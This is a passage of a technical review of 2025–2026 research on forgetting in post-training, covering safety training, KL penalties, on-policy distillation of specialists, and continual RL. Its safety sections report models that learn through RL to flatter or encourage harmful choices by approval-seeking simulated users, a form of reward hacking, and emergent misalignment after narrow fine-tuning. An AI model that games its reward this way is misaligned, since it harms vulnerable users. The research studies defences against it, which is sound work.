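| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

ThinkSafe was safer than GRPO after about a seventh of the training time, but its reasoning was slightly weaker. The version with forward KL closed most of the reasoning gap. It replaces SFT on harmless requests with a penalty for departing from the original model's full token probabilities, and this KL term improved both safety and reasoning. On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, ordinary ThinkSafe reduced the failure rate from 19.6 to 4.5 per cent and raised the average reasoning score from 76.1 to 78.4.

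A teacher model of similar size may not be a good substitute. Qwen3-1.7B's average reasoning score fell by 22.6 points when Lee and colleagues trained it on safety data from a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model.

These results are better than one might expect from Chen and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which SFT on a fixed set of the model's own answers caused severe forgetting. Lee's team used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and this probably limited forgetting. Their data also included answers to harmless requests. The method can work only if the model can already refuse requests, so it may fail on a base model without safety training.

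### Safety training before reinforcement learning

Safety training that comes before RL can also affect what a model learns from RL. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on conversations with simulated users. The reward was a second model's prediction of how satisfied the user would be. Half the users were cautious and half wanted approval, often for something harmful such as drinking again. A model could please the second group by encouraging them, which is a form of reward hacking, or by being warm and attentive without encouraging harm. The researchers measured how much more a model encouraged or flattered these users than the cautious ones.

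RL can reinforce harmful encouragement only if the model sometimes produces it. Each run used 600 prompts with five responses each, and half of the prompts were for users who wanted approval. A model that encourages harm in one response in a thousand would do so only once or twice in the 1,500 responses to those users, so RL would have almost nothing to reinforce. A model that encourages harm in one response in five would do so at least once for two thirds of these prompts. Safety training can therefore limit what RL reinforces by making harmful responses rare before RL begins.

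To test this, the team trained two 7-billion-parameter base models in an environment where the model acts as a life coach. Both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. In this environment, protection against becoming harmful therefore seems to come from chat training, which includes safety training, and not from size alone.

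Larger chat models became less harmful than smaller ones in the life-coach environment, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. They became more harmful than smaller ones when a general assistant gave advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). The team compared base and chat models only in the life-coach environment, so these correlations don't show that safety training itself made models more harmful in the other two.

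Differences in the prompts explain much of the reversal. The life-coach prompt stated that the user was vulnerable, whereas the general assistant had to infer from the user's style that they wanted approval. Giving the general assistant a therapist's role removed the positive correlation with size, but the correlation came close to the life-coach result only after the team also stated the vulnerability and removed the differences in style. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they also learn to exploit subtler cues.

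The frequency of harmful responses before RL did not predict how well the buffer would work. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with no measurable difference between the two groups of users, yet the 4-billion-parameter model ended up more harmful than the two smaller models. Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that SFT and off-policy RL would bypass the buffer, because they can train a model on responses it would never write. This follows from the mechanism, but they trained only with GRPO, so they did not test it.

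### Robustness to any nearby policy

A developer who releases a model can't control how others fine-tune it, so some researchers try to make safety training survive later fine-tuning. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues introduced one such method, FRPO (fine-tuning robust policy optimisation), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (February 2026). They first trained several models for safety with GRPO, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems with many different settings. The safety reward fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, though larger models lost less. Most settings kept the divergence below 0.3 nats per token, and above that level the models also stopped being helpful.

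FRPO therefore maximises the reward of the worst policy within a given KL distance, $K$, of the current one:

$$\max_\theta\;\; \min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\,\le\, K}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The inner problem has an exact solution. The worst policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{-r/\lambda}$ and rescales, which is the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty with the sign of the reward reversed. Here $\lambda$ is smaller when $K$ is larger. With $\lambda$ fixed, the reward term becomes

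$$-\lambda\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 0.9, while another earns 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 otherwise. Their average rewards are equal, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ this term is 0.9 for the first and 0.45 for the second. A policy about 2 nats from the second could fail 94 per cent of the time. FRPO therefore favours consistently good policies over those with occasional failures, which later training could make common. As $\lambda$ grows, the term approaches the average reward, and the method becomes GRPO.

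FRPO needs no extra computation, since it only changes how GRPO combines the rewards in a group. Across 48 combinations of later fine-tuning data and settings, a Mistral model trained with FRPO kept more of its safety reward than one trained with GRPO. It still learned from the later fine-tuning, with an accuracy of 56.2 per cent on the new mathematics problems, compared with 55.5 for GRPO. Weakening the KL penalty during safety training, by using a smaller $\beta$, made the model more robust to later fine-tuning, because FRPO could search further from the reference for a stable policy.

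The clearest numbers come from a test that used no safety data. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples.

| Mathematics training | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | Programming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 | 42.3 | 62.5 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 2$ | 73.0 | 64.5 | 62.4 |
| FRPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 73.4 | 53.6 | 61.8 |

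The model trained with FRPO kept 22 points more of its mathematics score and learned programming equally well. But $\lambda$ has to suit the spread of the rewards, and the best value here was ten times as large as in the safety experiments.

In experiments, FRPO succeeded at KL divergences where its theorem does not guarantee success. The theory limits the KL divergence of whole responses, but the team chose $\lambda$ using KL per token. At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of 60 nats, far outside the distance for which they chose $\lambda$.

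Others move safety training even earlier, into pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a simplified world of drugs and their effects, in which a harmful request asks how to cause a bad effect. When they removed all the text that answered such requests, 43.2 per cent of harmful requests still succeeded after later harmless fine-tuning, because the models could infer the answers from ordinary facts about side effects. Removing every mention of bad effects brought that rate close to zero but reduced accuracy on safe questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent. The team's method keeps the side effects and inserts a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage. This trains the model to check its own output and stop if it is unsafe. With this method, 2.2 per cent of harmful requests succeeded, and accuracy on safe questions was 75 per cent. These models had 135 million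 parameters. In 1.7-billion-parameter models pretrained on web text, the method also reduced the damage that harmless fine-tuning did to safety.

### KL penalties against emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, discovered in 2025, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty prevents this in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They used SFT to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful answers in four areas. The penalty had a coefficient of 0.1 and measured divergence from the original model only on the fine-tuning examples. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions.

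| Fine-tuning data | No defence | KL penalty | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

In every area, the penalty removed more than 90 per cent of the misalignment on general questions, although the team calculated the penalty only on examples from one narrow area. This is direct evidence that a KL penalty on one set of prompts can protect behaviour on others.

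The more a new task contradicted the model's existing behaviour, the more the KL penalty hindered learning. One task swapped the meanings of arithmetic symbols. Ordinary SFT reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three versions with changed meanings, but SFT with the penalty reached only 0 to 1 per cent, no better than before training. When the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language it had probably seen little of, it scored 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without. In RL on school mathematics, a penalty with $\beta = 0.1$ lowered the final score only from 90.7 to 87.7 per cent.

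The last column of the table shows the method Kaczér and colleagues recommend, which mixes 5 per cent of ordinary, harmless examples into the training data. They chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did, and excluded refusals. This method prevented misalignment at least as well as the KL penalty and still let the model learn the changed arithmetic. But 11 to 15 per cent of the model's general answers were incoherent, compared with about 2 per cent or less with the penalty. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences between the two methods mean little.

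The protection from a KL penalty may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spread again after very little further training without the penalty. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers would therefore have to keep the penalty in every later run, even when it stops the model from learning the customer's task.

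## Training specialists separately and merging them by distillation, 2025–2026

When a model goes through several stages of training, a later stage can undo part of an earlier one. DeepSeek found that R1's programming scores could fall while its helpfulness reward rose, and Qwen3 lost a few points in mathematics and programming after its first RL stage. Since 2025, several developers have responded by training a separate specialist for each domain with RL, then distilling the specialists into one student. Because the specialists don't share weights, training one can't damage another's skills. But interference can return when the developer merges them, and Song and Zheng warn in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) that good specialists do not automatically produce a student with all their strengths.

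### How on-policy distillation works

The simplest way to merge specialists is SFT on their answers. The student then trains only on text that the specialists wrote. If it later makes a mistake that no specialist would make, it has to continue from a point that its training never covered. Song and Zheng cite an older result on imitation learning showing that the worst-case total error from such mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of an answer could quadruple the error.

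In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher only marks. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, describes the steps:

1. The student samples a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher calculates the probability that it would have given to each token of that response. This takes a single pass, since the teacher doesn't write anything itself.
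3. Each token gets an advantage, which is positive if the teacher finds the token more likely than the student does:

$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

4. A policy-gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The updated student then writes the next batch.

A token has an advantage of −2.30 if the student assigns it probability 0.5 and the teacher 0.05, and an advantage of 1.39 if the student assigns it 0.2 and the teacher 0.8. The average of $-A_t$ over the student's samples is the reverse KL from student to teacher, so training lowers that divergence.

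One of the company's examples is a question that looks like arithmetic but asks how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan. A small Qwen3 student treated it as arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the final answer, which followed from the text before it. RL would have given the whole response a single low reward.

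The method is closely related to KL-regularised RL, as the two objectives show:

$$\text{RL:}\;\; \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[\,r\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \qquad\quad \text{Distillation:}\;\; \max_\theta\; -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}})$$

Thinking Machines implemented distillation by changing one line of RL code to replace the reference model with the teacher. In RL, the KL term keeps the model near its starting point while the reward drives the learning. With the teacher as the reference, the KL term drives all the learning by pulling the student toward a better model, and no term measures how far the student has moved from its own starting point.

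Like distillation, KL-regularised RL minimises the reverse KL to a target, which in its case is the optimal policy $\pi^*$. If a specialist has reached that optimum, distilling it into a copy of the original model has the same solution as repeating the specialist's RL run, but provides feedback on every token. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with RL, then distilled the result back into the base model. The student matched its teacher in fewer than 10 gradient steps, compared with 70 for RL, and the company estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. This saving applies only to copying the skill, since the teacher first had to learn it through RL.

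Like RL, this form of distillation can reinforce only what the student samples, so developers usually start with SFT to bring the student close enough to the teacher.

### Recovering behaviour after new training

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on the company's internal documents, which damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. It then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to restore that ability. The table gives scores in per cent.

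| Model | Questions about the documents | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Qwen3-8B itself had generated the answers in the chat data, but no proportion of chat data preserved the original IFEval score. In a separate test, SFT on a model's own fresh answers lowered its IFEval score at every practical learning rate, much as Chen and colleagues found with Self-SFT. Thinking Machines thinks that such training gradually moves the model away from the policy that generated the answers. Distillation avoids this because the samples are always new and the teacher never changes.

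The distillation stage used general chat prompts and none of the documents. It restored most of the lost instruction-following, and knowledge of the documents rose by five points. A KL penalty towards the original model during the document training might have slowed learning, whereas here distillation pulled the model back towards the original after it had learned the documents. The experiment covered one model and two tests, so we don't know how many other abilities were restored.

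### DeepSeek-V4

In June, DeepSeek (2026) described DeepSeek-V4, whose last major training stage is on-policy distillation. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token. V4's post-training largely follows that of DeepSeek-V3.2, but distillation replaces the stage that trained one model with RL on a mixture of tasks.

For each domain, such as mathematics, programming, agent tasks or instruction following, DeepSeek trains a specialist with SFT and then GRPO. It also trains separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, by varying the length penalty and the context limit during RL. More than ten of these models then teach one student, which minimises

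$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_i)$$

where $\pi_i$ is a teacher and $w_i$ its weight. The student learns from whichever specialist suits the prompt, so the mathematics specialist marks its answers to mathematics problems.

Thinking Machines compared student and teacher only on the token that the student sampled. DeepSeek compares them on the whole vocabulary at every position. Both methods have the same average gradient on fresh samples, but DeepSeek chose the full comparison because the sampled version has noisy gradients and often makes training unstable. Storing probabilities for more than 100,000 tokens at every position would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the teacher's final internal state, a much shorter list of numbers, and recalculates the probabilities from it.

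According to DeepSeek, this way of merging largely avoids the losses that often come with averaging weights or with mixed RL. DeepSeek's benchmark tables compare V4 with other developers' models and with V4's own variants, but not with its teachers or with a V4 model merged in another way, so they can't confirm the claim. V4 scored 95.2 per cent on the February 2026 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition, which shows that the recipe can produce a strong model, but how much distillation contributed is unknown.

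Other developers use similar methods. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also learned from more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). InfiX AI's *InfiX-V1* (2026) follows DeepSeek's method but starts the student from the averaged weights of several SFT models. For agent tasks, InfiX AI replays a recorded history of actions and tool results, and the student writes only the next turn. This avoids running the tools, but it makes the training less on-policy because, as Song and Zheng point out about replay in general, the student did not produce the history it continues from.

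### Step 3.5 Flash and Beam

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (February 2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters. StepFun started all the specialists from one SFT model and trained them with RL in areas such as mathematics, code, tool use, long documents and human preferences. The specialists then generated answers to prompts from the SFT stage. StepFun removed answers with faults such as mixed languages or excessive reasoning, and trained a new student on the rest by SFT. This distillation is off-policy and resembles the third stage of DeepSeek-R1. After the merger, the model went through RL again.

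The student then had its own RL stage, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 at the end. RL with verifiable rewards raised its scores by 3.2 points on olympiad mathematics, 6.1 on programming contests and 10.6 on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. StepFun considers distillation more stable and efficient than combining the skills directly through RL, but these gains don't test that claim, because they were measured on the same model before and after RL. The company plans to try on-policy distillation next, hoping it will need fewer samples.

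In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a merger of just two experts into a model with 501 billion parameters. The agentic expert had learned to reason, program, search and use tools, while the alignment expert had learned to be helpful and safe in conversation. A problem in the alignment expert's training shows why a developer might separate such skills. Some of its tool-use tasks required it to question a simulated user, and it began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection had to add penalties to the reward to reduce them.

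Reflection first trained Beam's student with SFT on both experts' training data and on answers the experts had generated. SFT alone did not recover the performance of both experts, so Reflection then used on-policy distillation over the full vocabulary, without any outside reward. The agentic expert scored all the mathematics and programming responses, and the alignment expert scored all the safety and conversation responses. For instruction following and long documents, each expert scored a random half of the responses.

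A random split trains the student towards a compromise between the teachers. At each position, the average reverse KL to two teachers is lowest when the student's probabilities are the geometric mean of theirs, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one teacher gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.001. The compromise gives it about 0.09, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.45. Either teacher can therefore nearly rule out a token by giving it a very low probability. This is useful when only one teacher gives a mistake a low probability, but it could also suppress a skill that only one of them has.

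Reflection compared the student with the teachers that had marked each kind of task. The table gives seven of the 15 results.

| Benchmark | Agentic expert | Alignment expert | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 36.1 | – | 35.2 |
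| τ³ Banking (tool use) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

The student beat the better of its listed teachers on 11 of the 15 benchmarks and trailed by at most 3.2 points on the rest. A perfect copy of a teacher would only match it, so the improvements must come from something else, such as the combined SFT data, distillation from the other expert or chance.

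Reflection also checked whether the student was merely imitating one expert or the other depending on the prompt's style. It hid hard reasoning problems in conversational prompts and found no significant loss of performance. However, models sometimes failed to respond to small changes in a prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues before they behaved like the alignment expert, so the two sets of skills had not fully blended. The comparison with the teachers also does not show whether a single RL run on both experts' tasks would have produced an equally good model.

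### Distillation compared with mixed RL

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in November on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They used GRPO to train three specialists on different sets of mathematics problems, from GSM8K's school problems to the harder set used for DAPO. They then trained fresh copies of Qwen3-8B by on-policy distillation from one, two or all three specialists, and trained others by mixed RL on the same combinations of problem sets.

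On GSM8K and MATH-500, students distilled from a single specialist reached, on average, 97 per cent of that specialist's score. On three harder sets of competition problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), the same students scored lower than Qwen3-8B had before any of this training. The table gives the average change on the harder sets.

| Training | Change from Qwen3-8B, in points |
|---|---|
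| RL on one set of problems (the specialists) | −11.4 |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 |
| Mixed RL | −15.7 |
| Distillation from two or three specialists | −11.2 |
| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 |

Distillation lost less than mixed RL, but it still lost a lot. The choice of benchmarks partly explains the size of the specialists' own losses, because the team classed a benchmark as outside the training distribution if any specialist scored 97 per cent or less of the original model's score on it. This rule doesn't use scores from mixed RL or the distilled students, so the comparison between those two is fairer. But the team did not extensively tune the balance of tasks or rewards for either method, and better settings might change the 4.5-point gap.

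Wang and colleagues suggest that weak teachers and narrow data caused the losses. The specialists had become worse at competition problems, so distillation could pass this weakness on to their students. Qwen3-32B, which outperforms Qwen3-8B on most of these benchmarks, caused much smaller losses as the teacher. When the team kept this teacher and replaced a tenth of the school problems with problems from OpenR1, a broader collection, the student beat the original model on all five benchmarks. This supports their explanation, but they measured AIME by pass@8 in this test instead of average accuracy, and the new problems may simply have made the competition problems more familiar to the student.

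A synthetic experiment separates the effect of distillation from the effect of a damaged teacher. RL on problems with 11 to 14 arithmetic operations also improved a 100-million-parameter teacher on problems with 15 to 17. Its student gained 93 to 96 per cent of the teacher's improvement on the problems used in training, but only 76 to 86 per cent on the longer ones. A student can therefore nearly match its teacher on the training tasks and still miss some of the teacher's improvement on other tasks.

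Wang and colleagues also suspect that forgetting occurs because nothing in the objective preserves the original model's behaviour, so they added the original model as another teacher on programming prompts, while a specialist taught the student school mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2025 rose from 60.8 to 67.5, above the original model's 65.8, and its GSM8K score fell by only 0.2 points. Five of the eight scores outside the mathematics training improved. The original model is also the usual reference for the KL penalty, but here Wang and colleagues applied it to prompts outside the new task.

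### Where mixed RL does better

The team then tested whether students could combine skills learned separately. For example, a model trained on programming and on long documents had to answer questions about large collections of code. Distillation beat mixed RL by an average of 1.07 points on these tasks. This is weak evidence for distillation, because the students learned from stronger outside models, while mixed RL used only rewards. Both methods scored about a quarter below the best teachers.

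Mixed RL scored 46 per cent on the questions about code, against 44 for distillation, which did not improve on the original model. All scores on this test are even whole numbers, which suggests that it has 50 questions and that the two methods differ by one answer. Mixed RL also did better on ordinary programming tests in this setting, but it lowered the score on long documents from 40.5 to 38.8, while distillation raised it.

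Mixed RL had its clearest advantage in a synthetic test, where a three-layer transformer learned two arithmetic operations separately and then had to apply one after the other. Distilled students improved quickly but stalled at about 80 to 90 per cent accuracy. Mixed RL, after a short period of SFT, improved more slowly but eventually overtook them, and final results from five random seeds support this. Wang and colleagues explain that a distilled student has no independent signal of its teachers' errors, whereas RL can keep improving the model as long as the checker is right and the model can learn from it. A further RL stage after distillation, like StepFun's, could therefore correct some of the mistakes a student copies from its teachers.

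## Evidence that reinforcement learning also forgets, 2026

In four papers from the second half of 2026, RL without special protection often damaged a model's old abilities. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* had found that RL causes much less forgetting than SFT, and some researchers had concluded that it causes hardly any. The four papers narrowed that conclusion, and each proposed its own replacement for the usual KL penalty.

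### Learning new tasks in sequence

In July 2026, Luo, Wang and colleagues argued in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests had been too easy. Lai and colleagues had trained a Qwen2.5 model on question sets two to seven years older than the model, so it may have seen similar material in pretraining. A model that already partly knows a task needs to change little to learn it. Luo's team therefore built MRCL (multimodal reasoning continual learning) from five datasets released in 2025. The tasks are medical questions about images, finding the shortest path through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. Before fine-tuning, the model generally gave the right answers in MRCL a lower probability than those in Lai's tasks.

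The team trained Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text, on the five tasks one after another. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the tasks, measured right after training on each one and again at the end of the sequence. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The last column averages 11 scores on outside benchmarks, on which the original model averaged 59.5.

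| Training | Right after each task | At the end | Loss | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 | 53.1 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 | – |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 | 64.3 |

As in 2025, RL caused less forgetting than SFT, although the comparison is rough because SFT trained on answers without reasoning, while the RL models reasoned before answering. But RL still caused large losses. GRPO raised accuracy on Navigation, a path-finding task, to 46.1 per cent. Training on geometry then cut it to 11.0 per cent, below the 20.8 per cent the model had scored before any training.

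Luo and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.04$, limits learning without reliably improving retention. Their results support a slightly more favourable view, because the penalty reduced forgetting from 10.9 to 6.5 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.6 to 6.5 points in the 2-billion-parameter model. However, the smaller model learned so much less with the penalty that its final score was lower, at 42.3 per cent compared with 44.3 per cent without it.

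### Drift on old prompts and on new ones

Luo and colleagues blame a mismatch of prompts. GRPO's penalty measures drift on prompts from the current task, whereas forgetting happens on prompts from earlier ones. Let $\pi_A$ be the policy after task A and $J_A$ the expected reward on that task. They prove that later training can change this reward by at most

$$|J_A(\pi_A) - J_A(\pi_\theta)| \;\le\; B\,\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_A(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_\theta)}$$

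where $B$ is the range of the reward and $T$ the maximum length of a response. $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_A$ is the forward KL per token, averaged over prompts from task A and text that $\pi_A$ writes in response. With a reward between 0 and 1 and responses of 200 tokens, a drift of 0.0001 nats per token can cost at most 10 percentage points. At 0.01 nats per token the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The bound therefore identifies the right quantity to control, but it gives a useful guarantee only for very small drifts. A large drift on old prompts also doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything.

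*RL's Razor* and Kaczér's experiments showed that drift on new prompts can still be informative. This is probably because all prompts share the same weights. The bound does not determine how much drift on old prompts a given drift on new ones will cause, and the amount can differ from task to task.

Developers often can't measure drift on old prompts because they no longer have the data or may not reuse it. EWC avoids storing old data by penalising changes to important weights, but estimating their importance takes extra gradient calculations. Luo's method, CPO (continual policy optimisation), instead uses the distance each weight moved while the model learned the earlier task. A policy-gradient step multiplies the gradient of a log-probability by the advantage, and the Fisher information is the average square of the same gradient. Weights with high Fisher information should therefore tend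 to move further. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared movement of weight $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta\theta_k)^2\big] = \eta^2\,\sigma_A^2\,C_k\,F_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma_A^2$ the average squared advantage and $F_k$ the weight's Fisher information. If the remaining factor, $C_k$, were the same for all weights, ranking them by expected squared movement would be the same as ranking them by importance.

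After each task, CPO adds the 2.5 per cent of weights that moved most in each weight matrix to a protected set $S$ (10 per cent in the smallest model). During the next task it minimises

$$\text{RL loss} \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{k\in S}\big|\theta_k - \theta_k^{A}\big|$$

EWC penalises the square of each change, while CPO penalises its absolute value, which keeps most protected weights almost exactly where they were. This difference had a large effect on final accuracy, which was 55.9 per cent with GSPO alone, 56.2 when CPO protected random weights, 57.4 when it protected the right weights with a squared penalty, and 67.3 with the full method. Luo and colleagues explain that a squared penalty allows small changes to many weights, which add up. But their theory leads to a squared penalty, so it does not explain why the absolute value works so much better.

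CPO was less successful on the smallest model, where average accuracy still fell from 65.3 to 53.8 per cent. In the 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4 per cent, but gains on the other outside benchmarks raised the overall average above the original model's.

### Losses that an average hides

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, studied such hidden losses in November. They trained Qwen3-VL models on a single MRCL task, either Navigation, the medical questions (MedBookVQA) or the jigsaw puzzles (Puzzle), and then tested them on ten outside benchmarks. To summarise the damage, they calculate the relative change on each benchmark, sort the changes from worst to best, and average the first $k$:

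$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Delta_{(j)}, \qquad \Delta_{(1)}\le\Delta_{(2)}\le\dots\le\Delta_{(10)}$$

Plotting $\Delta_k$ for every $k$ gives the worst-$k$ curve, which starts at the worst single benchmark and ends at the ordinary average. After GRPO on Navigation, for example, the 2-billion-parameter model's average rose by 0.4 per cent, but its score on CountBenchQA, which tests counting objects in pictures, fell by 40.5 per cent, from 82.5 to 49.1. The curve for this run starts at −40.5, passes −27.0 at $k=2$ and −21.3 at $k=3$, and reaches +0.4 at $k=10$. Of the 68 runs that learned their new task well enough to compare, 20 had an average change better than −5 per cent but lost more than 20 per cent on their worst benchmark.

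The largest drop in a GRPO run, 67 per cent on CountBenchQA, was not hidden in this way. It occurred after training on the medical questions without weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero. Scores on all ten benchmarks fell in that run, by about 36 per cent on average.

The table gives the percentage change on the worst benchmark for each model size and task. The GRPO column is for training with weight decay, and the last column is for Kumar's method, content-free anchoring (CFA).

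| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | CFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Navigation | −40.5 | −33.2 | −3.5 |
| 2B, MedBookVQA | −31.4 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| 2B, Puzzle | −24.8 | −28.4 | −9.1 |
| 4B, Navigation | −1.2 | −6.3 | −0.1 |
| 4B, MedBookVQA | −25.0 | −16.8 | −3.6 |
| 4B, Puzzle | −25.8 | −7.8 | −5.5 |
| 8B, Navigation | −15.0 | −14.2 | −3.1 |
| 8B, MedBookVQA | −8.1 | −7.6 | −1.8 |
| 8B, Puzzle | −28.5 | −9.6 | −4.4 |

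CFA kept the worst drop between 0.1 and 9.1 per cent. Every baseline that the team ran on all nine combinations lost at least 36 per cent on some benchmark in at least one combination, though none did so in all nine. EWC had the worst result, with one model's score on reading documents falling from 64.4 to 3.8. Kumar and colleagues think this is because EWC estimates the importance of each weight only once, and the estimate goes out of date after about 120 training steps.

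The worst score across ten benchmarks is a noisy measure, because chance alone will lower at least one score even if the model has lost nothing. For the smallest model, the standard deviation of a CountBenchQA score was 3 to 4 points, so CFA's drop of 3.5 per cent on that benchmark may be noise. Drops of 25 to 40 per cent are too large to be noise, and three runs of each method on Navigation gave the same ranking.

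### Random tokens as anchors

To protect abilities it can't list in advance, CFA compares the model with its original version on meaningless text. Before training, Kumar and colleagues generate 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, each token drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. The original model processes these sequences, or anchors, once, and the team stores a summary of its next-token predictions. During RL, the loss includes a penalty at each position of

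$$w\,\cdot\,\frac{1}{d}\,\Big\|\sum_v \big(\pi_\theta(v) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\big)\,e_v\Big\|^2$$

where $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the list of $d$ numbers that represents the token inside the model. Moving probability from "big" to "large" changes the sum little if their embeddings are similar, whereas KL treats all tokens as unrelated. The weight $w$ is high where the original model was choosing between a few likely tokens and low where it was nearly certain or had no preference.

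Random text can protect real abilities because all inputs pass through the same weights. Suppose training on Navigation moves the weights in a direction that would damage counting. If this movement also changes the predictions on random tokens, the penalty opposes it. Kumar and colleagues express this with a transfer coefficient $\kappa$, the largest ratio of an ability's sensitivity to the anchors' sensitivity over the directions in which training moves the weights. If the drift on the anchors is $\varepsilon$, the drift on the ability's real inputs is at most about $\kappa\varepsilon$. If some harmful direction has no effect on the anchors, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Random anchors also can't resolve a conflict in which the new task requires changing behaviour that an old ability depends on, so protecting that ability takes real examples of it.

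The team also tried anchors from real datasets covering five kinds of ability. With 320 anchors, real data protected the model better than random tokens. From 640 anchors on, random tokens did at least as well, and with 1,280 the worst drop on Navigation was 3.5 per cent with random tokens and 14.1 per cent with real data. In tests on six further benchmarks, the real anchors preserved the model's ability to read text in images, which they covered, but not its ability to understand diagrams, which were missing from the anchor data.

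The choice of inputs seems to matter more than the choice of distance. When the team replaced CFA's distance with KL but kept the random tokens and the weights $w$, the worst drop was 5.8 per cent and accuracy on Navigation reached 91.9 per cent. With the ordinary KL penalty on Navigation prompts, the worst drop was 33.2 per cent and accuracy reached 75.7 per cent. The two runs also differ in other ways, including the RL algorithm, so the inputs may not account for the whole gap.

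CFA also worked on small models from two other vision-language families, InternVL and Gemma, where it reduced GSPO's worst drops from 43 and 48 per cent to 5 and 4 per cent. On four text-only models, however, RL caused far less forgetting, so CFA had little to prevent. The severe losses in Luo's and Kumar's experiments are therefore evidence about vision-language models and don't overturn the earlier results on text.

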